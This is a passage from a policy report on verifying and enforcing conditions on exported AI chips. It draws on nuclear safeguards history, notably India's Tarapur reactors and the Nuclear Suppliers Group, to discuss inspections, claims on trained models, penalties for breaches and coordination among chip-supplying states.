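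| Records | Inspectors may read the job log, the repair log and the bills for any job above the reporting threshold |
| Off limits | Model weights, training data, code and customers' messages |
| Other buildings | Access within 24 hours if the supplier shows evidence that a registered chip is there |

Twenty-four hours' notice is probably short enough for checking hardware. An operator that had secretly moved 5,000 accelerators elsewhere would have to bring back and reconnect 625 servers with eight chips each. At about 130 kilograms per server, they would weigh more than 80 tonnes. Even two hours' notice is far too long for checking software, because an engineer can stop a hidden training run and delete its files within minutes.

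Shorter notice would not solve this, because inspectors need longer than that just to get through the security gate. The clause should instead require the operator, as soon as it receives notice, to preserve its records and send the host's office a fresh hash of the log. Inspectors could then check the log against the office's daily hashes and the power meter, and ask staff to account for any hours that do not match.

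The cables are worth examining too. A large conventional training run needs very fast links between thousands of chips, while a site used only for inference, or answering users' questions, can work with much less. If an operator has declared a building for inference and inspectors find 10,000 accelerators joined by the kind of network used for training, the operator should have to explain why it bought that network. The network would not prove that anyone had trained a model, because some large models also need fast links for inference.

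If two inspectors took five minutes to find a server, open it and check one accelerator, they would need 25 hours for the 300 checks required to notice that 1 percent of the chips were missing. If every chip also identified itself over the network, they could examine about 30 by hand in two and a half hours.

### Protecting trade secrets

Operators would worry about more than model weights. A competitor might learn something from how an operator cools its servers or lays out its network, and a customer might not want anyone to know that it has rented 20,000 chips for the spring. American inspectors would particularly worry operators, since the leading AI companies are American.

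Centrifuge plants posed a similar problem. Their owners did not want inspectors to see how the machines worked, but inspectors needed to enter the halls to check that nobody had rearranged the pipes to make bomb-grade uranium. In 1983 the countries with this technology agreed on a compromise with the IAEA and Euratom. Inspectors can enter the halls within two hours of asking, four to 12 times a year at a plant of moderate size. They follow an agreed route from which they can see the pipework but not the inside of the centrifuges. The Additional Protocol has a more general version, called managed access, which lets a state cover equipment or restrict a route as long as inspectors can still answer their question another way.

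A data center's operator could cover proprietary cooling equipment and remove customers' names from racks and screens. Inspectors would leave their phones outside and use instruments that both sides had examined beforehand. A device could test a chip's key and display only "registered" or "not registered". If inspectors needed to photograph a broken seal or a suspicious cable, the host could check that the picture showed nothing else before it left the building, but could not delete the picture. Each side would keep a sealed copy of the picture in case they disagreed later.

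The agreement should also bar inspectors from working for an AI or chip company for a few years after they stop inspecting, and make it an offence in both countries to pass on what they see. The supplier's government should promise not to use inspection findings in trade disputes. Host states will reasonably doubt that promise if the agency that sends the inspectors also promotes the supplier's exports.

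### Inspecting by video

Video would reduce the need for travel. Avellar and Grunewald distinguish between fixed cameras, which an auditor can watch at any time, and walkthroughs, in which a staff member carries a camera around the building as the auditor directs. They rate both as less effective than an in-person visit, mainly because an operator could stage a scene or use AI to generate fake footage.

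Nuclear and missile inspectors have used fixed cameras for decades. The IAEA puts its cameras in containers that reveal tampering, and in Iraq in the 1990s UN inspectors watched missile-engine test stands with remotely controlled cameras. A data center would need cameras that sign their footage with a secret key, so that the auditor could tell which camera recorded it. Avellar and Grunewald recommend placing each camera in view of another, so that anyone who interfered with it would be recorded. They also describe a nuclear system that adds laser scanners around the guarded items, so that someone would have to defeat both the cameras and the scanners to remove anything unnoticed.

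The best place for fixed cameras is probably the loading dock and other exits, because servers have to pass through them to leave. Cameras there would reveal less about the operator's equipment than cameras between the racks. They might miss someone carrying out a few chips in a bag, but not the removal of several hundred servers. They would not show how anyone used the chips that stayed.

Live video walkthroughs suit smaller sites. A site with 760 accelerators might have only 95 servers, and an auditor could see all of them in an hour. The auditor should choose the route during the call and ask for things the operator could not have prepared, such as opening a particular server or holding a fresh code up to the camera. These requests will offer less protection as AI-generated video improves, so the auditor should also have the chips in view answer a cryptographic challenge. A signal-delay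 check could then confirm that the chips were in roughly the right place.

### Who should inspect

| Inspector | Main advantage | Main weakness | What the supplier state would learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier officials | They know what the supplier wants to find out | Hosts may see them as spies or competitors | Everything they are allowed to see |
| Accredited auditors | They can hire staff quickly | The company they inspect may be paying them | Whatever their contract lets them report |
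| The host's regulator | It can enter buildings and punish false statements | It may want to protect a local industry | Whatever the host agrees to share |
| An international body | Other countries are more likely to trust it | No such body exists for data centers | Perhaps only its conclusions |

BIS could start soonest by using its own officials, but it would quickly run out of them. If two inspectors spent two days a year at each of Malaysia's 117 approved data center projects, they would need 468 working days in total. At 100 days a year on site per inspector, Malaysia alone would require nearly five inspectors. Some of the projects may have no American accelerators, but the very large ones would need more than one visit.

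Avellar and Grunewald favour accredited auditors, whose numbers could grow with the chip trade without a matching increase in BIS staff. BIS would have to assign the auditors itself and collect their fees from exporters or operators, since a company that chooses its own auditor can also replace one who finds too many problems. BIS officials could repeat a few inspections without telling the auditor, and withdraw accreditation from a firm that had missed obvious problems. Even then, an auditor would need the host's permission to enter and could not compel anyone to answer questions.

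The host's regulator has that power. It may also be the only inspector that some countries will accept, and it could inspect every company's chips without treating American ones differently. But a government that has spent years attracting data centers may not want to discover that one of them is breaking the rules. The supplier could reduce this problem by sending its officials or an auditor with the regulator on randomly selected visits. Euratom and IAEA inspectors already share inspections in Europe, and each can check the other's work.

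An international body would be the best answer to suspicions of commercial spying, but it would take years to create. The IAEA was founded in 1957 and made its first inspection in 1962. Each year it now spends roughly €150 million on safeguards and carries out about 3,000 inspections and other visits. A supplier state might also learn less than it wanted, because the IAEA keeps most of its findings confidential. Washington might be told that a data center had complied with the agreement, but not who had trained a model there. If it wanted the names, dates and sizes of training runs, it would have to negotiate for them separately in the reporting terms.

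For the next few years, the most workable arrangement is probably for the host's regulator and an accredited auditor to inspect together, with supplier officials joining some of the visits. The agreement should contain a fallback clause modelled on the stronger nuclear ones. If the regulator missed two scheduled inspections, or refused to let the auditor join them, the supplier's own inspectors could enter within a number of days fixed in the clause. If the clause only promised consultation, as India's nuclear agreement does, the host could keep them out for as long as the talks continued.

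## Claims on the models produced, and remedies after a breach

Inspectors may discover an undeclared training run only after it has finished. By then the supplier state will care most about the resulting model, which it never shipped, and about how it can penalize the host for the breach. Nuclear suppliers claim rights over what their exports produce and have several remedies for a breach, most of which were tested in India's case after 1974.

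### From a fuel delivery to plutonium

The claim on produced material depends on a phrase in Section 123, which covers nuclear material "used in or produced through the use of" American exports. Plutonium is therefore subject to American conditions whether it comes from American fuel in a French reactor or French fuel in an American reactor.

The Tarapur power station near Mumbai is one example. General Electric built its two reactors, which started up in 1969. Each held 40 tonnes of fuel, and the operator replaced about ten tonnes every 18 months, according to the magazine *Business India* (1993). The dates below come from the Wisconsin Project's *Stopping the Indian Bomb*, which followed one batch of uranium. The project is an American research group that campaigns against the spread of nuclear weapons. The plutonium figure assumes 7 kg per tonne of spent fuel, which is plausible for reactors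 of this type.

| Stage | Date | What would carry American conditions under Section 123 |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery to India | 1987 or 1988 | 10 tonnes of low-enriched uranium |
| Manufacture into fuel | By 1989 | The same uranium |
| Removal from the reactor | By 1992 | Spent fuel containing about 70 kg of plutonium |
| Cooling in a pool | Until about 1993 | The same spent fuel |
| Reprocessing, if the United States agrees | Later | 70 kg of separated plutonium, or nearly nine significant quantities |

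France was supplying Tarapur's uranium by then, but the reactors were still American, so the plutonium would be covered in full. If India later used that plutonium as fuel, suppliers would generally also claim any new plutonium the fuel produced.

The Tarapur agreement dated from 1963, before Congress wrote these conditions into law. India maintained that the plutonium would be free of all controls once the agreement expired in 1993. The 1978 act required the President to seek equivalent rights over earlier exports and their products where existing agreements lacked them, but the partner still had to consent.

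### Why a model is harder to claim

A model trained on American accelerators is also "produced through the use of" an export, so a chip agreement could borrow the phrase. But a claim on plutonium works partly because of the material's properties, so a similar claim on a model may not work as well.

| | Plutonium in one Tarapur reload | A trillion-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Size | About 70 kg, in ten tonnes of spent fuel | About two terabytes |
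| Making more | Requires more fuel and more reactor time | Requires copying a file |
| Detection | Radiation, heavy casks, a reprocessing plant | Looks like any other large file once encrypted |
| Further processing | Accountants can follow the quantity | More training can change every weight |
| Return | The holder no longer has it | The holder may have kept a copy |
| Useful life | Thousands of years | Perhaps a year or two before better models overtake it |

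Only the last row helps the supplier. A stolen model loses much of its advantage as newer ones appear, but it can still do any harm it could do when it was stolen.

Nuclear accountants can also divide a claim, but dividing a claim on a model makes little sense. Suppose a developer uses 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP on the 50,000-accelerator site, then trains the model further with 10^25 FLOP on Chinese chips. American chips have supplied 92 percent of the training compute. If the developer later adds another 2 × 10^26 FLOP on Chinese chips, the American share falls to 36 percent. No one can return or inspect 36 percent of a model, so an agreement would have to cover the whole model or none of it. It would also have to specify whether the claim ever lapses.

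A developer might avoid the claim through distillation, which means training a new model to imitate an old one's answers. The new model could run on different chips and share none of the old one's weights. A rule could still cover the new model, but to enforce it, officials would have to prove where the training answers came from.

### The American control on model weights

The United States briefly had a rule of this kind. In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule created a new entry on the export-control list, 4E091, for the weights of models trained with 10^26 FLOP or more. Exporters would have needed a licence to send these weights abroad or transfer them within a foreign country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would have refused licences for most destinations by default.

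The rule also covered models that foreigners trained abroad. BIS extended its foreign direct product rule to them by treating a data center as a plant and the chips as "major components" of it. Model weights were subject to American export law if the chips used to train them were. Further training on uncontrolled chips would not have removed the American claim on the weights.

Suppose an Emirati company trained the trillion-weight model in Malaysia, with its own staff and data. At 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, the model would have been above the threshold, so the company would have needed an American licence to send the weights home, and would probably not have got one. A French company would have had an easier route, because France was one of the 18 allies whose companies could use an exception if they met security conditions.

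But the Emirati company could have published the weights, and BIS would have had no claim on them. The control exempted open-weight models because BIS judged that their benefits outweighed their risks for the time being. It also exempted closed models that were less capable than the best open one, since there would be little reason to steal them. This second exemption would have covered more closed models each time a better open model was released. That was sensible for a rule meant to stop theft, but a supplier that wanted a record of foreign training would have missed more models each year.

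BIS acknowledged that model weights are hard to control, because thieves could copy them and send them "anywhere in the world instantaneously", and after a single diversion it would be difficult to stop them from spreading. It gave this as a reason to examine every application closely. It also warned cloud companies in the United States to be suspicious when American subsidiaries of certain foreign companies wanted to train a controlled model, because the finished weights might go straight to the parent companies.

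Nobody ever had to comply with entry 4E091, the control on model weights, and Morrison Foerster reports that the November 2026 rule removed it. BIS still claims control over advanced chips worldwide, but it gave up its general claim over models made with them. The main restriction left on models is the limit on passing on weights in BIS's January 2026 terms for sales to China.

### What a claim on models could still provide

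A claim on a model could provide information even if it can't stop the model from being moved. The most useful duty would be to notify the host state's office before anyone outside the developer's company receives the weights. The office would learn who holds each large model, and an unreported transfer would be a breach even if officials could not prove any harm. The 2025 control would have collected some of this information through licence applications, but it did not set up a general register of models.

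The agreement could also give the supplier or host a right to test a model before its release. Testers would send it questions and tasks over a network, for instance to see how well it can break into computers, while the developer kept the weights. A dishonest developer might connect them to a weaker model. To make this harder, inspectors could hash the weights on the machines running the test and compare the result with a hash the developer filed at the end of the training run.

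That filed hash would also serve as a record of origin, like the obligation codes on uranium. If a copy of the model turned up on a server in another country, officials could show that it came from a particular run on particular chips. Because altering a single weight would change the hash, the data center should also keep a sealed sample of the weights. A lightly modified copy would still closely resemble the sample, though a distilled model would not.

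Host states might accept these duties more readily than a claim of ownership or a veto over exports. A foreign developer has supplied the data, the staff and most of the money, and will resent being told that its model belongs partly to the United States. Other countries could make the same claim. If American chip design justifies rights over a model, Taiwanese manufacturing and the Dutch equipment that prints the circuits arguably do too.

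### What a nuclear supplier can do after a breach

The U.S. Code requires a right of return in only two cases, when the partner sets off a nuclear explosion or when its IAEA safeguards agreement ends. A partner that secretly built an enrichment plant but stayed in its safeguards agreement would meet neither condition, although negotiators can add further grounds.

Section 129 of the Atomic Energy Act has a longer list of reasons to stop exports. Kerr and Nikitin explain that a country that isn't a recognised nuclear-weapon state loses American nuclear exports if the President finds that it has tested a nuclear device, ended or materially violated IAEA safeguards, or done work directly significant to making a bomb and not made sufficient progress towards stopping. Any country can lose them for materially violating its agreement with the United States or helping others to get the bomb. The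 President can waive the cut-off, but must send Congress a determination that stopping exports would seriously harm nonproliferation aims or otherwise endanger American security. Congress then has 60 days of continuous session to object.

This makes punishment the default once the President finds a breach. A chip agreement could copy the arrangement, since officials will often have commercial reasons to overlook a violation by a large customer. Letting an inspector's report start the process would be even better, because a President who wants to avoid a cut-off can decline to make the finding.

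The first of the nine conditions keeps safeguards in force even after cooperation ends. Otherwise, a partner could escape inspections by quitting the agreement, or the United States could accidentally release it from inspections by cutting off supply.

A return would be complicated under the newer agreement with India. The governments must consult first, and the United States would have to pay fair market value for what it took back, plus removal costs. Spent fuel also needs heavily shielded casks, and shipping a working reactor home is impractical.

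### India after 1974

Canada suspended nuclear cooperation with India within days of India's nuclear explosion in May 1974 and, after two years of talks, ended it permanently. Canadian engineers left behind an unfinished power reactor in Rajasthan. India completed it without them, several years late, and then built a series of reactors based on the Canadian design. India also kept running the research reactor that had made the plutonium for the explosion, with interruptions, until 2010.

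The Canadian cut-off therefore hurt India but recovered nothing. It also gave India a strong reason to learn to manage alone. India denied breaking its promise, saying the explosion was peaceful. Section 123 now closes that loophole by forbidding any nuclear explosive device.

The United States took longer to accept that its exports might have contributed. The historian Jayita Sarkar (2019) writes in *Not Much beyond “Carterpuri”* that by the summer of 1976 the Ford administration could no longer deny that India might have used American-supplied material in the test. A chip supplier could easily face a similar delay in working out whether a troubling model was produced with its accelerators.

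The United States was also in a weaker legal position than Canada because it had guaranteed fuel for Tarapur. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* (2011) calls the 1963 agreement anomalous for this reason. The Indian government told the Lok Sabha (1980), the lower house of parliament, that the United States had promised fuel until October 1993 and that India had promised in return to use no other fuel.

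Supply became unreliable as Congress debated the 1978 act. A 7.6-tonne consignment due in September 1977 was still waiting for a licence the following January, according to a statement to the Lok Sabha (1978). India then refused the comprehensive safeguards that the act required. In 1980 the NRC rejected two more licences. President Carter overruled it in June, and ThePrint, an Indian news site, reports that he telephoned half a dozen senators to save the sale of about 38 tonnes. The Senate let the sale go ahead by two votes.

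Carter had signed the stricter law, but he did not want to damage relations with India soon after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Even then, only part of the fuel arrived promptly. The Indian government told the Lok Sabha (1981) in April that it had received the 1979 shipment but not the one for 1980. The administration had told Congress that later shipments would have to meet the stricter law's conditions.

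India's foreign minister complained that a law passed in 1978 could not change an agreement made in 1963 (Rajya Sabha, *Oral Answers to Questions*, 1982). He had a point, since the United States had changed its terms after India had built its power station around them. American officials could reply that India's bomb test had changed the circumstances first. As a compromise, the two governments agreed that France would replace the United States as the fuel supplier.

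An American embargo on spare parts continued to hurt. Business India blames it for cutting each reactor's capacity from 210 megawatts to 160, a loss of 24 percent. Leaking steam generators were probably the immediate cause, but a shortage of parts would have made the generators harder to repair.

The larger argument was about the spent fuel. In *Tarapur*, a 1984 legal brief, the Wisconsin Project argued that India had already breached the agreement by announcing that it would be free to use the plutonium from that fuel in weapons after 1993. The group wanted the United States to suspend fuel supplies through France and, if that failed, to demand early repayment of development loans. It warned that the threat to withhold fuel would disappear once the supply contract ended.

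The United States did not take this advice. French supply ended in 1993, and India Environment Portal's *France stops supply of uranium* quotes an Indian defence analyst who thought India should now do what it liked with the spent fuel. India instead agreed to continue IAEA safeguards at Tarapur. It still needed foreign fuel for the reactors, and that need probably influenced it more than the American legal case did.

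There is no public record of the United States using its right of return against an unwilling partner. It has recovered nuclear material with the holder's help, as in 2016, when Japan sent it 331 kg of plutonium from a research facility. The plutonium in India's 1974 device could not be recovered, and a demand for the rest would have tested whether Washington was willing to act when India refused.

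When the United States resumed nuclear trade with India in 2008, Congress tried to keep the threat of cutting off supply. It had waived the penalty for India's 1998 tests but not for any future test. It also provided that India's fuel reserve should be "commensurate with reasonable reactor operating requirements", because a country with decades of fuel in storage would have little to fear from losing its supplier.

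### Remedies for a breach involving chips

A chip supplier has a similar range of penalties. For the site with 50,000 H100-class accelerators, they might work like this:

| Remedy | Likely effect | How soon it hurts |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse new chips | The site falls behind its competitors | After a year or more |
| Refuse replacement chips | The site shrinks by about 225 chips a year | After many years |
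| Refuse software updates and repairs | Existing software still runs, but faults and security holes accumulate | After months |
| Put the operator on the Entity List | It loses American suppliers and probably some customers | Within weeks |
| Penalise the host state | Other exporters press their government to act | Hard to predict |
| Demand the chips back | The site closes, if the host cooperates | Within weeks |

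An embargo on replacement chips would be much weaker than the embargo on parts for Tarapur. At the failure rate used for the chip register, the site would lose only 900 accelerators, or 1.8 percent, in four years, and the operator could keep spares. Withholding specialised network and cooling parts might cause more trouble, because one failed switch can idle many chips.

Software gives the supplier somewhat more influence. The ban on servicing chips involved in a known violation would already require NVIDIA to stop helping the operator, but the operator could keep using the software it had. A chip that shut down unless it regularly received a signed permit would be a far stronger tool, close to an electronic right of return. NVIDIA has publicly opposed such "kill switches", partly because hackers might learn to use them, and many buyers would refuse to depend on a machine a foreign government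 could turn off.

Physical return would be easier for chips than for a reactor. The site's 6,250 servers weigh about 800 tonnes, which eight large cargo planes could carry. The agreement could offer compensation at current value, as the Indian nuclear agreement does, to reduce the host's objections. It should also let the host seal or destroy the chips under supervision instead of returning them, since the supplier mainly wants them out of use. Return, sealing and destruction all need the host's cooperation, and a government that had ordered the breach would probably refuse.

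The Entity List works best against a company acting without its government's support. When the host opposes the listing, the company's owners can sometimes start again under another name. The Bureau of Industry and Security has therefore threatened host states too. Besides import restrictions and a lower export status, the November rule mentions new chip licence requirements and temporary bans on exports to the companies and people involved. These penalties are severe enough for a government to take seriously, but Washington alone decides what counts as tolerating evasion, so a host has no agreed procedure for contesting the charge. An agreement could give the host a fixed time to investigate and correct the problem before the penalties begin.

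### Why future chips matter most

Tarapur's reactors stayed useful for decades, but they needed new fuel every 18 months. Accelerators need nothing from the supplier day to day, except perhaps software, but, as Belfield points out, they soon become uncompetitive. If computing per watt doubles every two years, a site with four-year-old chips will do a quarter of the work of a new site with the same power supply. An operator that expects to rent chips to demanding customers will therefore need further shipments.

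The supplier can strengthen this leverage by delivering in instalments. Instead of shipping all 50,000 accelerators at once, it could send 10,000 every three months, checking the latest report and inspection before each shipment. Like the limit on India's fuel reserves, this would keep the buyer dependent on future deliveries. Officials could also respond to a late report by delaying the next shipment, which they are more likely to do than impose a complete embargo.

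The operator would want a firm promise that later instalments will arrive if it complies. The supplier can give one, but the agreement should list the exceptions from the start. At Tarapur, the United States gave a guarantee without clear enough exceptions, then tried to add them by passing a law.

Withholding chips works slowly, and it is much less effective if the host can buy similar ones elsewhere. A host might also decide that one very capable model is worth losing future supplies. The supplier could delay the model's successor and make it more expensive, but it could not take away the existing model. If the host handed over a copy and promised to delete the rest, inspectors could not reliably confirm that it had.

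The host could also keep using the model after losing nearly all the chips. A trillion-weight model at 16 bits per weight fills the memory of 25 H100s, which have 80 gigabytes each. With some room for working memory, it could run on 32 chips in four servers. If the host sent back the other 6,246 servers, it could serve far fewer people. To prevent the model from existing, the supplier would have to act during the training run, which lasts at least 59 days, while the operator can still stop the job.

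## Getting other chip suppliers to ask for the same terms

A supplier state's threat to withhold the next shipment works only if the host can't buy something similar elsewhere. Nuclear exporters had this problem in 1975, when West Germany agreed to sell Brazil enrichment and reprocessing technology that the United States would not supply. Supplier states formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) partly to stop buyers from choosing whichever supplier set the loosest terms.

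### The rules of the Nuclear Suppliers Group

The NSG's guidelines have two parts. The first covers a "trigger list" of nuclear material, reactors and specially designed equipment, so called because exporting anything on it triggers a requirement for safeguards. The second covers dual-use goods such as precision machine tools and high-strength steel, which have many ordinary customers and face lighter conditions.

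Before a member exports anything on the trigger list, the buyer's government must formally assure the member that nobody will use the item to make a nuclear explosive. The buyer must also protect the item from theft. Since 1992 the buyer's country has needed IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear material, unless it is one of the five nuclear-weapon states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises. To pass the item on, the buyer must get the same assurances from the next country and, for the most sensitive items, the original supplier's consent.

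For decades the guidelines said only that members should "exercise restraint" in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology, but in 2011 the group adopted specific criteria. The buyer's country must belong to the NPT, comply with its safeguards agreement and have working export controls. According to the Arms Control Association, it must also have an Additional Protocol in force or, until then, suitable safeguards such as a regional accounting system. That alternative suited Argentina and Brazil, which inspect each other. Suppliers of enrichment plants should also try to deliver them in a form that the buyer can't copy.

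Members tell each other when they refuse an export. If the same buyer then approaches another member for essentially the same item, that member should consult the first before approving the sale. This "no-undercut" practice makes it harder for a buyer to get an item by trying one country after another. The refusal notices also give every member some intelligence about who is looking for what.

The second member can still go ahead after consulting. The guidelines are not binding, and each government applies them through its own law and faces no penalty for ignoring them. The group decides by consensus, so a single member can block a new rule or applicant, as China has done with India's application since 2016.

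### Exemptions and rival bids

In 2001 Russia delivered fuel to India's Tarapur reactors under the Nuclear Suppliers Group's exception for transfers essential to safety. Nearly all the other members had told Russia that the sale did not qualify, but the group could do nothing more to stop it.

India's 2008 exemption did more damage because the United States, which had pressed for the 1992 rule, asked the group to waive it for a partner. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand resisted the exemption until that September. American officials had suggested that the deal would lead to reactor sales, but the Arms Control Association notes that no American company has sold India a reactor since. Russia has started building four more reactors in India.

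When China joined the NSG in 2004, it had already agreed to supply two reactors to Pakistan, which has nuclear weapons and does not accept safeguards on all its nuclear material. China later supplied four more and began building another at the end of 2024. It argued that earlier agreements covered these sales, but other members doubted that they did. The reactors are under IAEA safeguards, as India's imported ones are. After the exemption for India, the United States was in a poor position to object.

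Buyers can also use competition between suppliers to get weaker terms without anyone breaking a rule. Saudi Arabia has invited bids for its first two large reactors from Russian, Chinese, French and South Korean companies. Supporters of the US-Saudi agreement argue that Russia or China would otherwise supply the kingdom with fewer safeguards. The Arms Control Association doubts this for enrichment technology, because neither country has sold it to Saudi Arabia despite existing cooperation. Russia's state nuclear company also prefers to sell fuel for a reactor's whole life, and a customer that enriches its own uranium needs less of it. These are good reasons to be sceptical when a buyer threatens to go to another supplier, but they apply less to reactors, because all four bidders want the contract.

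### Who makes AI chips

The market for advanced accelerators has far fewer suppliers, but no single country controls every stage.

| Stage | Main companies | Location |
|---|---|---|
| Design | NVIDIA, AMD, Google, Amazon | United States |
| Manufacture of the processor | TSMC, and Samsung to a lesser extent | Taiwan, South Korea |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |
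| Machines that print the finest circuits | ASML | Netherlands |
| Coating machines, inspection tools, specialised chemicals | Tokyo Electron, Lasertec and others | Japan |
| Alternative accelerators | Huawei, Cambricon and others, with SMIC as the main manufacturer | China |

A customer outside China that wants a leading accelerator will almost certainly buy an American design. American allies therefore don't compete with the United States in chips the way France and South Korea do in reactors. A buyer that the United States has refused can't order an equivalent Dutch chip instead.

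The allies matter mainly because they could help China catch up. SMIC cannot buy ASML's most advanced machines, which print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, so it uses older ones and exposes the same layer several times. This is slower and spoils more chips. Japan and the Netherlands both tightened their controls on chipmaking equipment in 2023 after American pressure, but under their own laws and control lists. If either country relaxed its controls, China could make more accelerators, which would make it easier for a host state to refuse American terms.

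### Training without American chips

Huawei doesn't publish production figures, so outsiders have to estimate them. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, cite researchers who thought the January rule on sales to China would let Chinese companies buy just under a million H200s. That was more than twice as many as the comparable accelerators Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026, which implies an output of less than half a million. Huawei reportedly planned to make about 600,000 Ascend 910C chips in 2026. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated in December 2025 that Huawei's 2026 output would be about 4 percent of NVIDIA's in computing power. These forecasts date from late 2025 and early 2026, so actual output may have been higher.

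China uses most of these chips at home, and its publicly known exports are small. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a plan to install 3,000 Ascend chips, then withdrew the remarks almost immediately. Brazil's plans look more solid. *Governo brasileiro negocia uso de chips chineses de inteligência artificial* (Machado da Costa, 2026) reported on December 3 that Serpro, the federal government's computing company, had finished testing Huawei equipment and was negotiating to install it.

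Chinese chips can certainly train a large model. In 2025 Huawei researchers described a model with 135 billion weights that they had trained on 13.2 trillion tokens, using 8,192 Ascend chips. By the usual approximation, that took

6 × (1.35 × 10^11) × (1.32 × 10^13) ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP,

which is just above the EU's threshold for extra duties.

A run ten times as large would need a much bigger cluster. An Ascend 910C has a peak 16-bit speed of about 780 trillion operations per second, roughly four-fifths of an H100's. Suppose a host state installed 50,000 of them and, because their software is less mature, they averaged only 30 percent of peak speed. They would perform about 10^24 FLOP a day and reach 10^26 in 99 days, which is slower than the 59 days the same number of H100s would take but still fast enough.

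Getting 50,000 chips would be harder, since that is about 8 percent of what Huawei planned to make in 2026, and Chinese developers want them too. The host would also need Huawei's engineers to keep the cluster running. One government that China particularly wanted to win over might get both the chips and the engineers, but several at once probably would not.

In May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world could violate American export law, because Huawei had probably developed or made them with American technology. If BIS is right, American law applies even to a cluster with no American chips. But its operator has already chosen to do without American suppliers, so it has less reason to fear losing them, and BIS would have no exporter to ask for records.

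### What a chip suppliers' group would share

A group of suppliers would be more useful for sharing information than for stopping members from undercutting each other, because the likely members do not sell competing accelerators. Its members would need at least four things in common.

| Shared item | Nuclear practice | Possible version for chips |
|---|---|---|
| Control list | Trigger list and dual-use list | Accelerators above a set TPP, high-bandwidth memory, chipmaking machines |
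| Refusals | Notices, then consultation before another member approves | The same, for chip orders and for large bookings of computing time |
| Register entries | None, since each supplier keeps its own accounts | Serial number, country and status, with the owner's name if records conflict |
| Reporting terms | Mostly IAEA safeguards | One threshold for training runs and one form for customer totals |

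The control list would need frequent changes. If every new chip needed unanimous approval at an annual meeting, the list would always be out of date. Members could instead let a technical committee revise the performance figures, with each revision taking effect unless a member objected within, say, 60 days.

Refusal notices would have to cover rented computing as well as sales. If BIS turned down a Chinese developer's booking in Malaysia, the developer might try an operator in the Gulf the following week. A notice should therefore name the developer, its parent company and the amount of computing it wanted. Members would have to amend their confidentiality rules to share these details, and would have to keep the notices from their own AI companies, which might compete with the developer.

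Singapore shows why register entries are worth sharing. Tham (2026), in *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*, reports 2025 statistics in which Singapore accounted for 22 percent of NVIDIA's global revenue from chip sales, while only 1 percent of the chips were used there. Most of the rest never entered the country, because companies with offices in Singapore had them shipped directly elsewhere. An official who saw only the sales records would wrongly look for those chips in Singapore. With a shared register, the country of sale and the country of installation would each hold part of the record for the same serial number, so officials could spot a chip that had a seller but no recorded site.

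Common reports would help governments detect developers who split a training run. Some members of the working group behind Tang and Tran's memo noted that if a developer could divide a sensitive job among ten clusters, officials might have to set their monitoring threshold ten times lower to catch it. For the remote-access rule, that would mean a threshold of 1.2 million TPP, or about 76 H100-class accelerators, which an ordinary research group might rent. Tang and Tran warn that lowering the threshold would bring many more lawful users under scrutiny. Governments could keep the higher threshold if they added up each customer's use across borders.

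A group of chip suppliers could start with only the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) began with seven members. Taiwan makes most of the chips, but it would be harder to include because many governments do not recognise it as a state. It belongs to neither the NSG nor the Wassenaar Arrangement, the main group for conventional dual-use goods. It could take part through a separate agreement with each of the other members.

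### Pax Silica and the older groups

The main group for dual-use goods outside the nuclear field is the Wassenaar Arrangement, which has 42 members and a control list that includes electronics and computers. Its members tell each other about some of the exports they refuse, but their practice is weaker than that of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, because a member that approves a sale another has refused is expected to report it afterwards rather than consult first. Russia is a member and can block decisions, which require consensus, so since 2022 the United States and its allies have increasingly agreed on new chip controls outside the arrangement.

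In 2024 BIS offered easier terms for some exports to countries that had adopted equivalent controls on certain chipmaking and quantum technologies. The offer gives governments a reason to copy American rules without waiting for unanimity, but does not require them to share information about end users.

Pax Silica has a broader purpose, which is to secure supply chains for goods and infrastructure ranging from minerals and energy to chips and data centers. The United States launched it with a declaration in December 2025. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia were among the first to sign. The Netherlands, home of ASML, and Taiwan, home of TSMC, took part in the first meeting without signing. Qatar, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and India joined early in 2026.

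The declaration is not binding, and it did not create a common control list, a system of refusal notices or a chip register. It is mostly about investment and avoiding dependence on China. G42's planned compute-reporting framework comes closer to what a supplier would want, but it is one company's project. Membership doesn't guarantee favourable treatment. Less than a year after Singapore signed, BIS named it as one of five countries with a high risk of chip diversion.

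Pax Silica could still be a good place to start because it already brings chip suppliers together with large hosts such as the UAE. The suppliers could agree on refusal notices first, because they need no new equipment and little money. Hosts could then join a shared register in return for faster licences.

### How the host states responded to the remote-access rule

Singapore quickly offered to help with inspections. According to Tham, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said on November 17 that Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, but could facilitate American checks on companies there and would act against businesses that used Singapore to evade the controls. Singapore had already let BIS inspect Megaspeed in June 2025, when officials checked goods, documents and end use. That inspection evidently did not settle the matter, since BIS blacklisted the company 17 months later.

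The two governments also agreed to work on practical arrangements for "trusted access" to American technology. A week later, *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* (Wong, 2026) reported that Singapore was working with the United States on enforcement while investigating whether Megaspeed had broken Singaporean law. This is close to the ideal response for a supplier state, because Singapore has offered access and can punish false statements under its own law. However, it has not publicly promised regular reports on who uses the chips.

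Malaysia's trade minister told data centers to comply, but he also asked for evidence. AsiaOne quotes him as saying that Malaysia had not received proof that any tenant had re-exported chips, and that he would need to know who was responsible and see the shipping manifests before acting. This is a reasonable request, and a shared register would make it easier to meet. BIS may hold the sales records and Malaysia the import records, but neither set alone shows whether the chips left the country.

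Malaysia also has reasons to avoid choosing a side. Mustaffa reports that American companies accounted for about 60 billion ringgit of approved investment in the first nine months of 2026, and companies from China and Singapore for about 38 billion each. According to a former manager of a Malaysian project, some data center operators had contracted for large amounts of electricity in advance and reserved half the capacity for Chinese clients. They would lose a lot if those clients stayed away.

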